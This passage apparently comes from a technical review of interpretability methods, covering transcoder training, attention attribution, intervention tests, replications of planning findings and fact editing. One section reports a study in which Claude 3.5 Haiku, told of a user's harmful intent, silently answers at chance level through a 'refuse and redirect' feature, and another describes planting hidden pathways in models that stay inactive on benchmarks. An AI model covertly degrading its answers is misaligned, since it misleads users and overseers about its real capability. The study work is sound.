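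The CLT's account could also be wrong for a reason unrelated to skipped layers. Text repeated as often as a licence could produce false datapoint features like the one in Olah's toy model. Lange's team has noticed that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which should be the simplest, and can't yet explain why. So the MIT licence may be an unusually hard case for a CLT.

### Whether the missing step matters

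One critic of the Boolean example argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it makes a circuit's predictions wrong on new inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. Lange's team thought the test was reasonable but had not run it. Judging by the network's formula, a lookup table could fail this test. If a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, then e = 2 and the other first-layer neurons are 0, so i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. A table made of four features like the simplified one above, one for each true case, would give 0.

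Lange's team does not accept that correct predictions on new inputs would be enough, because two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly and still use different steps, as the two sorting algorithms do to sort a list. The same reasoning answers another objection, that a single layer could compute the Boolean function. It could, but this network uses two, and a CLT is meant to find out how the network does it. The disagreement narrows if new conditions include interventions as well as new inputs, since deleting e in the Boolean network immediately reveals the difference.

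For language models, nobody knows which steps the model actually takes. Lange and colleagues concede that Gemma may retrieve the licence through a shallow lookup, in which case the CLT graph is right and the intermediate steps in the PLT graph are artifacts. PLTs also have a bias, since a feature that several layers compute jointly appears in a PLT graph as several nodes. When the two graphs disagree, at least one is wrong, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

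Another reader thought the licence example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. The team replied that the training loss encourages such omissions and that they were working on more cases. A more direct test would be to stop Gemma's late layers from reading the supposed intermediate features while the model completes the licence. Lange and colleagues recommend this kind of test but report it only for the Boolean network.

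### Changing the training

Lange and colleagues consider the most promising remedy to be adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors separately, so that writing equally to nine layers counts as 9 instead of 3. They had not yet trained a CLT this way. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) had already used separate norms for crosscoders, which describe the activations of several layers with one set of features.

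Jakob Hansen tried separate norms while training CLTs for Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how L0 was spread across layers. Decoder lengths also varied more, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh. He suggested that adding a loss term to penalise decoder length might help. The trial was informal, and the spread of L0 is only an indirect sign of skipped steps, but the result is some evidence that separate norms are not a simple fix.

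The shape of the penalty may explain why. In the earlier example, one decoder vector gave a value of 2 and a penalty of 0.964. With separate norms, a second vector raises the value to 4 and the penalty to 0.999, an increase of 0.035. With the joined norm, the increase is 0.029. Both are tiny compared with the penalty for another feature. Separate norms make a real difference only for weakly active features. At a value of 0.1 per layer, the penalty for writing to nine layers is 0.29 with the joined norm and 0.72 with separate norms. To penalize a strongly active feature for every layer it writes to, tanh would have to be applied to each layer before adding up the results. In the example, the penalty for writing to nine layers would then be about 8.7.

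Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. Training would also take much less computation, since a full CLT for an 80-layer model needs 3,240 decoder matrices, while one whose features each write to five layers needs about 400. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath had already listed such limits as a possible way to save computation. The limits would prevent an early feature from jumping across most of the network, but the incentive to skip steps would remain over short distances. The Boolean shortcut skips a step in the next layer, so even a limit of two layers would allow it.

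Lange and colleagues also consider penalising large differences in L0 between layers, but this penalty could make a CLT learn spurious features for layers that do little on a given input. They think it is more principled to reward features whose activations track the network's neuron activations at each layer, which would tie the CLT to the network's internal states as well as its outputs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tried a related constraint on a per-layer transcoder. They assigned each feature to a neuron and let it activate only when that neuron was among the most active in its layer. This did little harm to reconstruction, raising the share of unexplained variance by only 0.026. The same rule would not be enough to fix a CLT. In the Boolean network, the lookup feature for (1, −1, 1, −1) activates only when neuron e does, so it would satisfy the rule and could still write the final answer.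 Training would also have to require an active second-layer feature whenever the second-layer neuron is active.

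## Attention patterns and inactive features missing from the graph

A standard attribution graph also doesn't show why an attention head attended to one token instead of another, and it doesn't include features that stayed off. Better transcoder training would not fix either omission.

### Two circuits in one head

Researchers call the part of an attention head that sets its attention pattern the query-key (QK) circuit, and the part that determines what the head carries the output-value (OV) circuit. Let x be the residual stream at the position that is attending, the query side, and y the stream at a position it could attend to, the key side. Apart from a fixed rescaling, the head gives the pair a score:

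score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀWy, where W = W_QᵀW_K

The softmax function converts the scores for all available positions into weights that sum to 1. For two positions with scores of 4 and 2, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

An attribution graph includes the OV circuit but takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues chose behaviours for which this mattered little, but they also found many prompts for which it made their graphs "essentially useless". For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output and to features that promote "Sally", which shows only that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. It omits the induction step, in which a head attends to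 "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word. Researchers had already explained this mechanism in two-layer networks, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that the graph could be seen as a regression.

A reader who knows the earlier work can guess what is missing from the graph for induction. That is harder for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph attributes the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", and doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Searching by hand, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seemed to activate on correct options, and interventions showed that these were crucial. But they could only guess how the features directed attention.

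### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in much of this gap. They use SAEs to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. If feature i has direction vᵢ and activation aᵢ on the query side, and feature j has direction vⱼ and activation bⱼ on the key side, the score becomes

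score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(vᵢᵀWvⱼ) + terms for biases and SAE errors

Each term belongs to a pair of features. Suppose a query feature for needing an answer has an activation of 2, a key feature for correct answers has an activation of 3, and the head connects them with a strength of 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score and would add nothing if either feature were off. As with the edges of an attribution graph, the terms add up exactly for any choice of features, so an exact sum is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

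The number of query-key feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features. If 100 features are active at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of positions. There are far more pairs without a prompt to limit which features are active. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes a table for each head that pairs every query feature with every key feature. For a dictionary of 10,000 features, each table would have 100 million entries. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead look for a few low-dimensional parts of the query-key space that people can interpret, and trace high attention scores to queries and keys that align in those parts.

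Kamath and colleagues keep the task manageable by listing the largest terms first and examining only heads that matter to the output. To find those heads, they calculate how much of each edge a head carries:

head loading = aₛaₜ(vₜᵀOVvₛ) × attention weight

Here s and t are the source and target features, and O and V are the head's output and value matrices. This calculation is impractical between transcoder features several layers apart, because information can pass through many chains of heads. With five layers of 12 heads each, there are 13⁵ = 371,293 routes even if information passes through at most one head per layer. Kamath and colleagues therefore place SAE features at every layer, so that each edge crosses just one layer of attention. But edges through the MLPs are then no longer linear, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve.

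With this method, the Aunt Sally graph shows both steps of induction. On the token "Sally", query features for first names interact with key features for titles such as "Aunt", and this moves the information that the name belongs to an aunt onto the "Sally" token. On the second "Aunt", the heads that retrieve "Sally" respond partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues chose the 3% to 10% of heads that carried most of this edge and removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from only those heads' key inputs. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. They suspect they had to alter so many heads because others compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, altering fewer than half as many heads was enough.

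In the multiple-choice example, key features that represent a correct answer interact with query features that represent the need to answer a multiple-choice question. The key features also interact with a constant bias on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the model must answer such a question. Kamath and colleagues tested this account by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C. They could not fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

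The method also revealed a mechanism that Kamath and colleagues had not expected. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They had supposed that it first works out a banana's colour and then compares, but they found no clear evidence of this. In both cases, features on "banana" feed the features that decide the answer, which doesn't obviously explain why the answers differ. But different attention heads carry the information. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and the other when it doesn't. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. A graph with frozen attention would miss the comparison entirely, because it takes place in the QK circuit.

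Later work has used the method on less literal kinds of induction. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes a head that links "gleam" to the end of an earlier line that finished with "dream". One of the important features is for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line.

Explaining a position's score doesn't fully explain its attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. In the example with scores of 4 and 2, raising the second score to 4 cuts the first position's weight from 0.88 to 0.5, although no term in the first position's score has changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find which other positions matter. Many models also adjust queries and keys according to their position in the text. The residual stream doesn't contain that adjustment, so a list of feature pairs can miss it.

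### A study of withheld answers

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) includes a more demanding application. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, it answered only 62 correctly (48.1%). Guessing would score about 50%, and reliably choosing the wrong option would score close to zero. The result therefore looks more like the model losing access to the correct answer than systematically reversing it.

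The model still seemed to represent which option was correct, since the "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. But the heads that normally retrieve the correct option often attended to the wrong one. The researchers traced this to a query-side feature they call "refuse and redirect", which in ordinary text activates when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Steering against this feature raised accuracy to 93%. Steering only on the query side of some middle-layer heads had the same effect.

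The query-side result is good evidence that the feature affects the answer by changing where these heads attend. If the feature had worked mainly by promoting a wrong letter later in the network, changing the heads' queries would not have been enough. The heads' attention also shifted back towards the correct option after the intervention, as expected.

The evidence for the key side is weaker. The "refuse and redirect" feature barely interacted with "correct answer" features. Its interaction with features that detect harmful phrases was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs, which lowers the score of any token where those features are active. For this to make the heads prefer the wrong option, it has to lower the correct option's score more. Yet suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not consistently restore the answer. Strengthening it on the wrong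 option raised accuracy only to 81%, and the researchers had to steer more layers, starting earlier. They suggest that the model may assess harm through several features over many layers. SAE errors also interact with the refusal feature in ways the researchers have not worked out.

So the study provides much stronger evidence for one feature's influence on one group of heads than for the complete circuit. Anthropic presents it as preliminary, and it covers only one model and one question format. The base model, which hadn't yet been trained as an assistant, answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements, but the study doesn't establish whether later training created the mechanism or used an existing one.

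### Trained replacements for attention

Attribution by feature pairs still treats each original head as a unit, which may be a mistake. Researchers suspect that one head can take part in several unrelated operations and that one operation can span several heads. They call this attention superposition. If it is common, the pairs for a single head may mix several mechanisms and show only part of each.

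In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea with multitoken transcoders. Each feature reads from one position and writes to another, using a fixed combination of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers limited each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and the features were harder to interpret. In another experiment, an SAE trained on the heads of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. Both results suggest that the natural units of attention span multiple heads, and perhaps multiple layers. But multitoken transcoders use the network's own attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns form.

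To explain the patterns, the same team trained query and key features in matched pairs, so that each query feature interacts only with its own key feature. A thousand pairs then give a thousand interactions instead of a million. With one-dimensional features, the team struggled to get the normalised error in the attention pattern down to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active features well below the head's dimension. About a thousand induction features provided nearly all of the explanation, and adding more did not help. The team suspected that one-dimensional pairs are too limited and turned to higher-dimensional ones.

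An older proposal, *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, trains one transcoder for the queries and another for the keys to capture only the parts that affect the attention pattern. Much of the variation in attention scores occurs among positions whose attention weights are practically zero, so a dictionary trained to reproduce all of it would waste capacity.

Sparse attention modules replace a whole attention layer. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced one called Lorsa in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it replaces the 32 original heads with about 32,000, of which 128 are active at each token. Each new head writes in a single direction, so its output is as easy to label as an SAE feature's. On the smaller Pythia-160M, Lorsa's automated interpretability scores were better than those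 of SAEs in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3 and about the same in 15. Lorsa also split known behaviours into finer parts, with individual heads for induction on surnames or abbreviations.

Lorsa's heads are less independent on the QK side, where 32,000 heads share only 256 distinct circuits. Smaller QK circuits hurt performance, so He and colleagues kept the original size and made groups of heads share weights. The replacement still has eight times as many parameters as the original layer. Lorsa's errors correlate in size and direction with those of SAEs trained on the same layer, so the two methods may be missing the same things. In early attempts, He and colleagues failed to find heads that supply the queries or keys of later heads, as the first step of induction does.

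Lorsa raises the same question of faithfulness as a transcoder, because it is trained to match the attention layer's output, not the original attention patterns. He and colleagues report that its QK circuits don't merely copy the original ones. An explanation of where a Lorsa head attends therefore describes the replacement. The original network could use a different arrangement of heads to produce the same output from different positions or for different reasons.

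Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa heads with transcoders and list the feature pairs behind each head's attention. The Lorsa team calls this combination a complete replacement model, where "complete" refers to the parts replaced. The announcement gives no measure of how closely the combination follows the original model.

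Another approach is to change the network itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that gives GPT-2 sparse attention patterns. In ten pruned attribution graphs, the retrained model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs to account for 90% of the attribution through attention. The transcoders for both versions had replacement scores above 80%, but that score doesn't test an explanation of attention. The simpler circuits also belong to the retrained model and may not describe how the original GPT-2 did the same tasks.

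### Features that stayed off

In the withheld-answer study, the important event was that heads did not attend to the correct option. A standard attribution graph would show almost nothing there, because an edge through a head shrinks with the attention weight. The graph also includes only active features, so it omits any MLP feature that others have switched off, even if the answer depends on that feature being off.

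*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion to the original circuit-tracing paper, provides the main example. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people or for questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose a question about a person adds 3 to a "can't answer" feature's input, and features for a familiar name add −5. The total is −2, so the feature is off and the model answers. With an unfamiliar name, the input stays at 3 and the model declines. The graph for the familiar name shows the features that produce the answer, but not the "can't answer" feature or the −5 that switched it off. If the model then makes up a fact, the graph can't show why it didn't decline.

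A researcher who suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph and examine its inputs, including the negative ones. It is hard to know which to add because nearly all of the dictionary's millions of features are inactive on any one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by using pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Batkin", and considering only features active in at least one prompt of each pair. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin, so they may be suppressed in the prompt about Jordan.

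Comparing two prompts works when the researcher already has an idea of what the model might have done instead. Attribution graphs are attractive partly because they don't require such a hypothesis. The comparison also misses any feature suppressed in both prompts, and a badly chosen pair can show differences unrelated to the answer.

To search with less guidance, Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features one at a time and seeing which inactive ones switch on. Li's experiments suggest that many would, at least among TopK features. The search would also miss inactive features that two or more active features can each suppress alone. If two name features each contributed −5 to the "can't answer" feature in the example, its input would be −7. Removing either one would raise the input only to −2, so the feature would stay off and the search would miss it.

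## Testing a traced pathway by intervening on the network

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so its edges are only hypotheses about the original network. A researcher can test an edge by changing a feature in the original network and checking whether the effect matches the graph. If the graph for "DAG" is right, suppressing the features for the word "Digital" should weaken the features that promote an initial D, which should then make the answer "DAG" less likely. Ablation scores for whole circuits show whether a set of parts is enough to produce a behaviour, whereas this kind of test can also check the steps between those parts.

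### Changing a feature in the original network

The original network contains no transcoder features, so the researcher has to intervene on a feature by editing the MLP outputs it would contribute to. If a feature with activation a writes the vector d to a layer, changing its activation to a′ means adding (a′ − a)d to that layer's MLP output. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and editing each layer's output this way while the network runs can count the same effect twice.

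Suppose the MLP in layer 2 writes 1 to a direction in the residual stream, and the MLP in layer 3 responds by writing another 1, for a total of 2. A cross-layer transcoder might describe both with one feature that writes 1 at each layer, so removing the feature should bring the total to 0. But if a researcher subtracts 1 at layer 2, the MLP in layer 3 no longer receives its signal and writes 0. Subtracting 1 at layer 3 as well takes the total to −1 instead of 0.

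Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the network on the prompt and store its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose the features to change, their new activations and a range of layers.
3. For each layer in the range, add (a′ − a)d to the stored MLP output.
4. Run the network again with these MLP outputs and the stored attention patterns fixed. After the end of the range, let the MLPs respond normally.

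In the example, the correction at layer 3 now starts from the stored output of 1, not from 0, so the total is 0 as it should be.

The drawback is that changes have no further effects through the MLPs inside the range. If the range ends at layer 5, suppressing a feature at layer 1 may weaken another at layer 3, but the outputs of the MLPs in layers 4 and 5 stay fixed. The result therefore depends on where the range ends. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layers 13 and later, which promote "A", "DA" and "DAG". If the range ends before layer 13, those features can still change. As the range extends past them, the effect on "DAG" should shrink, even if the graph is correct.

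An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range. The changed feature alters the inputs to features at the next layer, and the CLT computes their new activations, continuing layer by layer to the end of the range. The researcher then puts the resulting residual stream back into the network. This method includes the change's indirect effects within the range, but the CLT computes them, so they don't independently test the CLT. Errors can also build up as the CLT repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking graphs.

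### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In their graph, the model works out the last digit of the answer separately from its approximate size. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate features for that combination, which activate features for sums ending in 5. Features for the rough sizes of the two numbers lead to features for sums near 92. The two pathways combine in features for sums ending in 95.

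To test whether the last-digit and magnitude pathways are separate, the researchers set each group of features to the negative of its original activation. Suppressing the features for a final 6 suppressed the whole last-digit pathway but left the magnitude pathway mostly intact, including the features for sums near 92. Suppressing the magnitude features had the opposite effect. Both results are evidence that the pathways are separate.

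The model's new answers are harder to explain. With the final 6 suppressed, it confidently answered 98. The magnitude pathway could have supplied the 9, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining digit to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should leave 6 + 6 and give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these digits. The graph had predicted that the last digit would change and the approximate size would not, but the explanation for the 8 came after the result and does not account for the 91.

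Even the successful predictions are consistent with more than one account of how the model adds. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint review by several laboratories, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen point out that attribution graphs don't seem to recover this structure and instead show "lookup table" features for particular combinations of inputs. They have also observed that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in a network's representations. Suppressing the features for 6 and 9 could change the last digit whichever account is right.

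### Tests of whole graphs

Case studies test only the pathways that researchers chose to examine. Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring how much each ablation changed the model's output probabilities. A feature's influence over all paths in the graph predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

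They then measured the effect of each ablation on the features downstream, using constrained patching from the layer where the feature reads to two layers later. The Spearman correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. This correlation compares only rankings, so if the graph gave three influences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and the measured effects were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.01, it would still be 1. It also doesn't reflect whether a feature strengthens or weakens its target, because the influence measure has no sign. The result is therefore good evidence that graphs can identify the stronger connections, but not that they predict the size or direction of an effect.

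A stricter test makes the same change in the original network and the local replacement model, then compares their full responses. Ameisen and colleagues did this with attention patterns frozen in both models. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones to measure how each model had responded. They tried adding random directions, adding the directions that features read from, and changing features at an earlier layer. They consider the last closest to what happens in normal use.

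One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 (an angle of about 37°) would leave an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 even if the replacement model's response had the ideal length, so most of the error at this stage probably comes from the difference in direction.

The disagreement compounded significantly over later layers. The direction of the response became gradually less accurate, while errors in its size could become extremely large. Larger dictionaries made the errors in size worse and, if anything, made the direction slightly less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors arise because the local replacement model holds the normalisation divisors fixed, while the original network recalculates them.

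Per-layer transcoders and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders had lower squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest ones the error accumulated slightly faster over several layers than in CLTs. CLTs were therefore not clearly more faithful on this test, although they produce simpler graphs.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

Some predictions are almost certain to succeed. Suppressing feature A with attention frozen removes the contribution to feature B that the edge between them measures. If the intervention ends at the layer where B reads its input, the effect on B is guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues therefore say that the real test is the knock-on effects. If A excites B, B excites C and C promotes a word, B is bound to fall, but the changes in C and the word could differ from what the graph predicts. Those later steps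 are also where the two models' responses diverge.

Most of the case studies change whole supernodes and check only whether the activity of other supernodes rises or falls. The researchers also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect, which gives a false claim several chances to pass. If a false claim had an independent 10% chance of passing at each layer, it would pass at least once in 12 layers 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²). Results at neighbouring layers are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 10%.

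The changes are also often large. Setting a feature to zero may barely affect the output, so researchers commonly set it to a negative multiple of its original activation. In the acronym study, reversing the "say _A" feature had little effect, and the predicted effect appeared only at −5 times its original activation. Ameisen and colleagues think they need such large changes because an intervention captures only part of a mechanism, and the "say _A" group contained just one feature. But a CLT's features never have negative activations on real text, so these interventions put the network in a state that the CLT would never represent.

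Other studies also search over intervention strengths. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a circuit for reasoning that competes with one for copying. The researchers searched for the best settings by strengthening the first by factors from 1 to 30 and reversing the second by factors from −1 to −30. This corrected every answer the model had got wrong. The result shows that these features can control the answer, but a search for the best setting is weaker evidence about how the model normally chooses an answer.

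An intervention that puts the network in an unusual state can also produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but constructed examples show that it can also activate a hidden pathway that produces the behaviour the researcher expected.

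In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then tested distributed alignment search, which trains an intervention to produce a chosen answer. On a task about gender, when the planted pathways affected individual units, 81% to 100% of the method's successes worked mainly through those pathways. Their detector identified these cases with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 (0.5 is chance), provided that the pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range.

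These pathways were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how common natural ones are. Ameisen and colleagues also don't train their interventions. But choosing the best layers and strengths is still a search for effective interventions, though a more limited one than training, and it could favour settings that work through a route the network doesn't normally use.

### Coarse claims and fine ones

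A coarse claim about a circuit can be right even when more detailed claims are wrong. Suppose a graph predicts that suppressing three features separately will lower a target by 3, 1 and 1, but suppressing the first actually lowers it by 1, the second lowers it by 4, and the third raises it by 1. Every individual prediction is wrong, but if the effects add up, suppressing all three lowers the target by 4, close to the predicted 5. Ameisen and colleagues make roughly this kind of coarse claim for their circuits. They think their descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level" but leave much room for improvement, since a fully faithful graph should predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other.

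The claim that a network handles an answer's last digit and its magnitude separately is a coarse claim of this kind. A researcher can use it to predict which part of the answer an intervention should change, but not which digit will replace the old one. Coarse claims still need a comparison, because a large enough change to almost any feature might disrupt the output. The most informative later studies include random features or rival pathways for comparison.

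### Replications and tests of planning

Several groups have built their own versions of the method, and their graphs reproduce many of the original findings. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind wrote a joint review, in which Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe the graphs as generally sensible, with some uninterpretable parts and gaps. In many cases, the graphs had too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits. Most of the replications used small models, whose behaviours were often simpler than those of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

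One finding that carried over to other models is that Claude answers a question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by first identifying the state as Texas. Hanna and Ameisen note that Gemma-2-2B has a similar-looking circuit, and Arora and colleagues traced the same kind of reasoning through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

Hanna and Ameisen also ran a test that separates direct effects from indirect ones. In their graphs for sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". They tested this in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, setting the "accountant"-type planning features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplying them by five where it had not. When the right article was "an", zeroing the features made it less likely and boosting them made it much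 more likely. When it was "a", the models' usual choice, neither change had much effect. Zeroing random features occasionally did harm, but boosting random features didn't help.

They then repeated the changes with all other features frozen, so the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the features did harm as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features, as shown in the graphs. This is better evidence for the graphs than a direct effect would be, because the prediction could easily have failed. But the test froze all the other features together, so it doesn't show that the ones promoting "a" and "an" were responsible.

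The evidence for longer plans is more mixed. The 2025 companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku studied how the model continues "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline before the model wrote its second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and injected one for "green", the final word changed only if they intervened at that newline. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the line end with it 70% of the time.

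Hanna and Ameisen tried something similar with the Qwen-3 models. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for its rhyme by −3 and injected those for a different rhyme at seven times their usual activation. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while they normally rhyme correctly about 60% of the time. So the features at the end of the first line influenced a word several tokens later.

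Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the models wrote the rest of the line to suit the new rhyme. They removed the last word from lines written with and without the intervention, then steered the models towards the new rhyme as they finished both kinds of line. The models produced that rhyme about equally often for both. They had chosen a rhyme in advance, but there was little sign that they had prepared the rest of the line for it.

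Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation* (2026) repeated the Claude intervention at every position in the prompt, using four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and several open CLTs. In all seven combinations of model and CLT, the intervention worked at only one position, as it had in Claude. In Claude that position was the newline, but here it was the last token before the rhyming word in six combinations and the token before that in the seventh. The injected word became probable enough to change the generated text in only two combinations (with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85).

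Most of the random features that Jacopin tried also had their greatest effect at the last token, although their effect was usually far smaller. An intervention at that token has the shortest route to the output. A single effective position can therefore show planning only if it lies well before the word that the intervention changes.

Jacopin also let the models write the whole final line after an intervention at the newline. On Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of 703 out of 720 lines. The number of lines ending in its rhyme group rose from 21 to 38, but these counts include lines that repeated "around" at the end. Without those lines, the number rose from 17 to 23, which could easily be due to chance and so is little evidence of planning.

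These tests may have failed because Jacopin chose the wrong features. He had selected features by the words they promote, whereas the Claude study had found them with attribution graphs. So he tried an intervention on Gemma that needed no features. He replaced the newline's entire state, at every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in the last word of the previous line. The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, and chance could again explain the difference.

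The models are much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, so Jacopin doesn't regard the result as a refutation. But his experiments also show how much a result can depend on the strength of the intervention and the choice of injected feature. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25 across the combinations, and the Claude study had not reported the strength it used. In one case, one injected feature raised the target word's probability by a factor of 3.5, while another raised it by a factor of 33,860, though only to 0.009.

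### Editing a fact

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used factual edits to find the features that carry a piece of knowledge. They changed a small part of Gemma-2-2B's weights so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They then used the same CLT to draw attribution graphs for one prompt before and after the edit. Features related to Paris disappeared, and features for Rome, Italy and Roman mythology appeared.

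They tested the selected features on up to 24 edits by constrained patching in the unedited model. Activating features that had appeared should promote the new answer, and suppressing those that had disappeared should weaken the old one. Changing one feature rarely did much, so they changed the top 5% together. For comparison, they tested the same number of features from a simple ranking by influence in the graph. The table shows how the answer's logit changed relative to the average logit. The filtered sets exclude features whose activations changed no more than they did on prompts about other subjects.

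| Test | Features selected by the edit | Features ranked by influence |
|---|---|---|
| Promote the new answer | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Promote the new answer, filtered | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Suppress the old answer | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Suppress the old answer, filtered | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Both methods generally did better than random selection. The edit helped to find features that promote the new answer, but the ordinary ranking was as good or better for suppressing the old one. This supports attribution graphs, because the graph of the unedited model identified features that strongly affect its answer. However, Friedman and Song tried several strengths and layer ranges and reported each set of features at its best setting, so the effect sizes are weak evidence of how much the features contribute in normal use.

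The edited model is also harder for the CLT to reconstruct, because the CLT was trained on the original. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, so more of the new mechanism was hidden in error nodes. The edit also may not store the fact the way the network normally would. Many of the new features appeared in the layers and at the token position where the editing method makes its changes. One of these features appeared in 12 of 25 edits, most of them about unrelated facts, which suggests that it reflects the editing method rather than the knowledge.

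## Tracing circuits in the network's own neurons

A circuit made of neurons doesn't need a CLT or other trained substitute. Each node is a number the network computes, so there is no reconstruction error and no dictionary that could introduce a mechanism the network lacks. Researchers had mostly rejected neurons because a circuit seemed to need thousands of them, most with no clear meaning. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues showed that a few hundred can be enough, and by November several researchers were arguing that most neurons do have a clear meaning.

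A circuit traced in the network's own neurons can still leave out steps or describe them wrongly. The researcher estimates each neuron's importance with a linear approximation, drops the neurons and edges with low scores, and labels the rest by looking at text that activates them.

### Activations instead of outputs

Most recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron reads the residual stream through two vectors. If g is the stream's dot product with the "gate" vector and u its dot product with the other, the neuron's activation is

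h = g × σ(g) × u

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the neuron is nearly off when g is very negative. The activation can be positive or negative because u can be either. The down-projection matrix then multiplies each activation by its neuron's output vector and sums the results to give the MLP's output.

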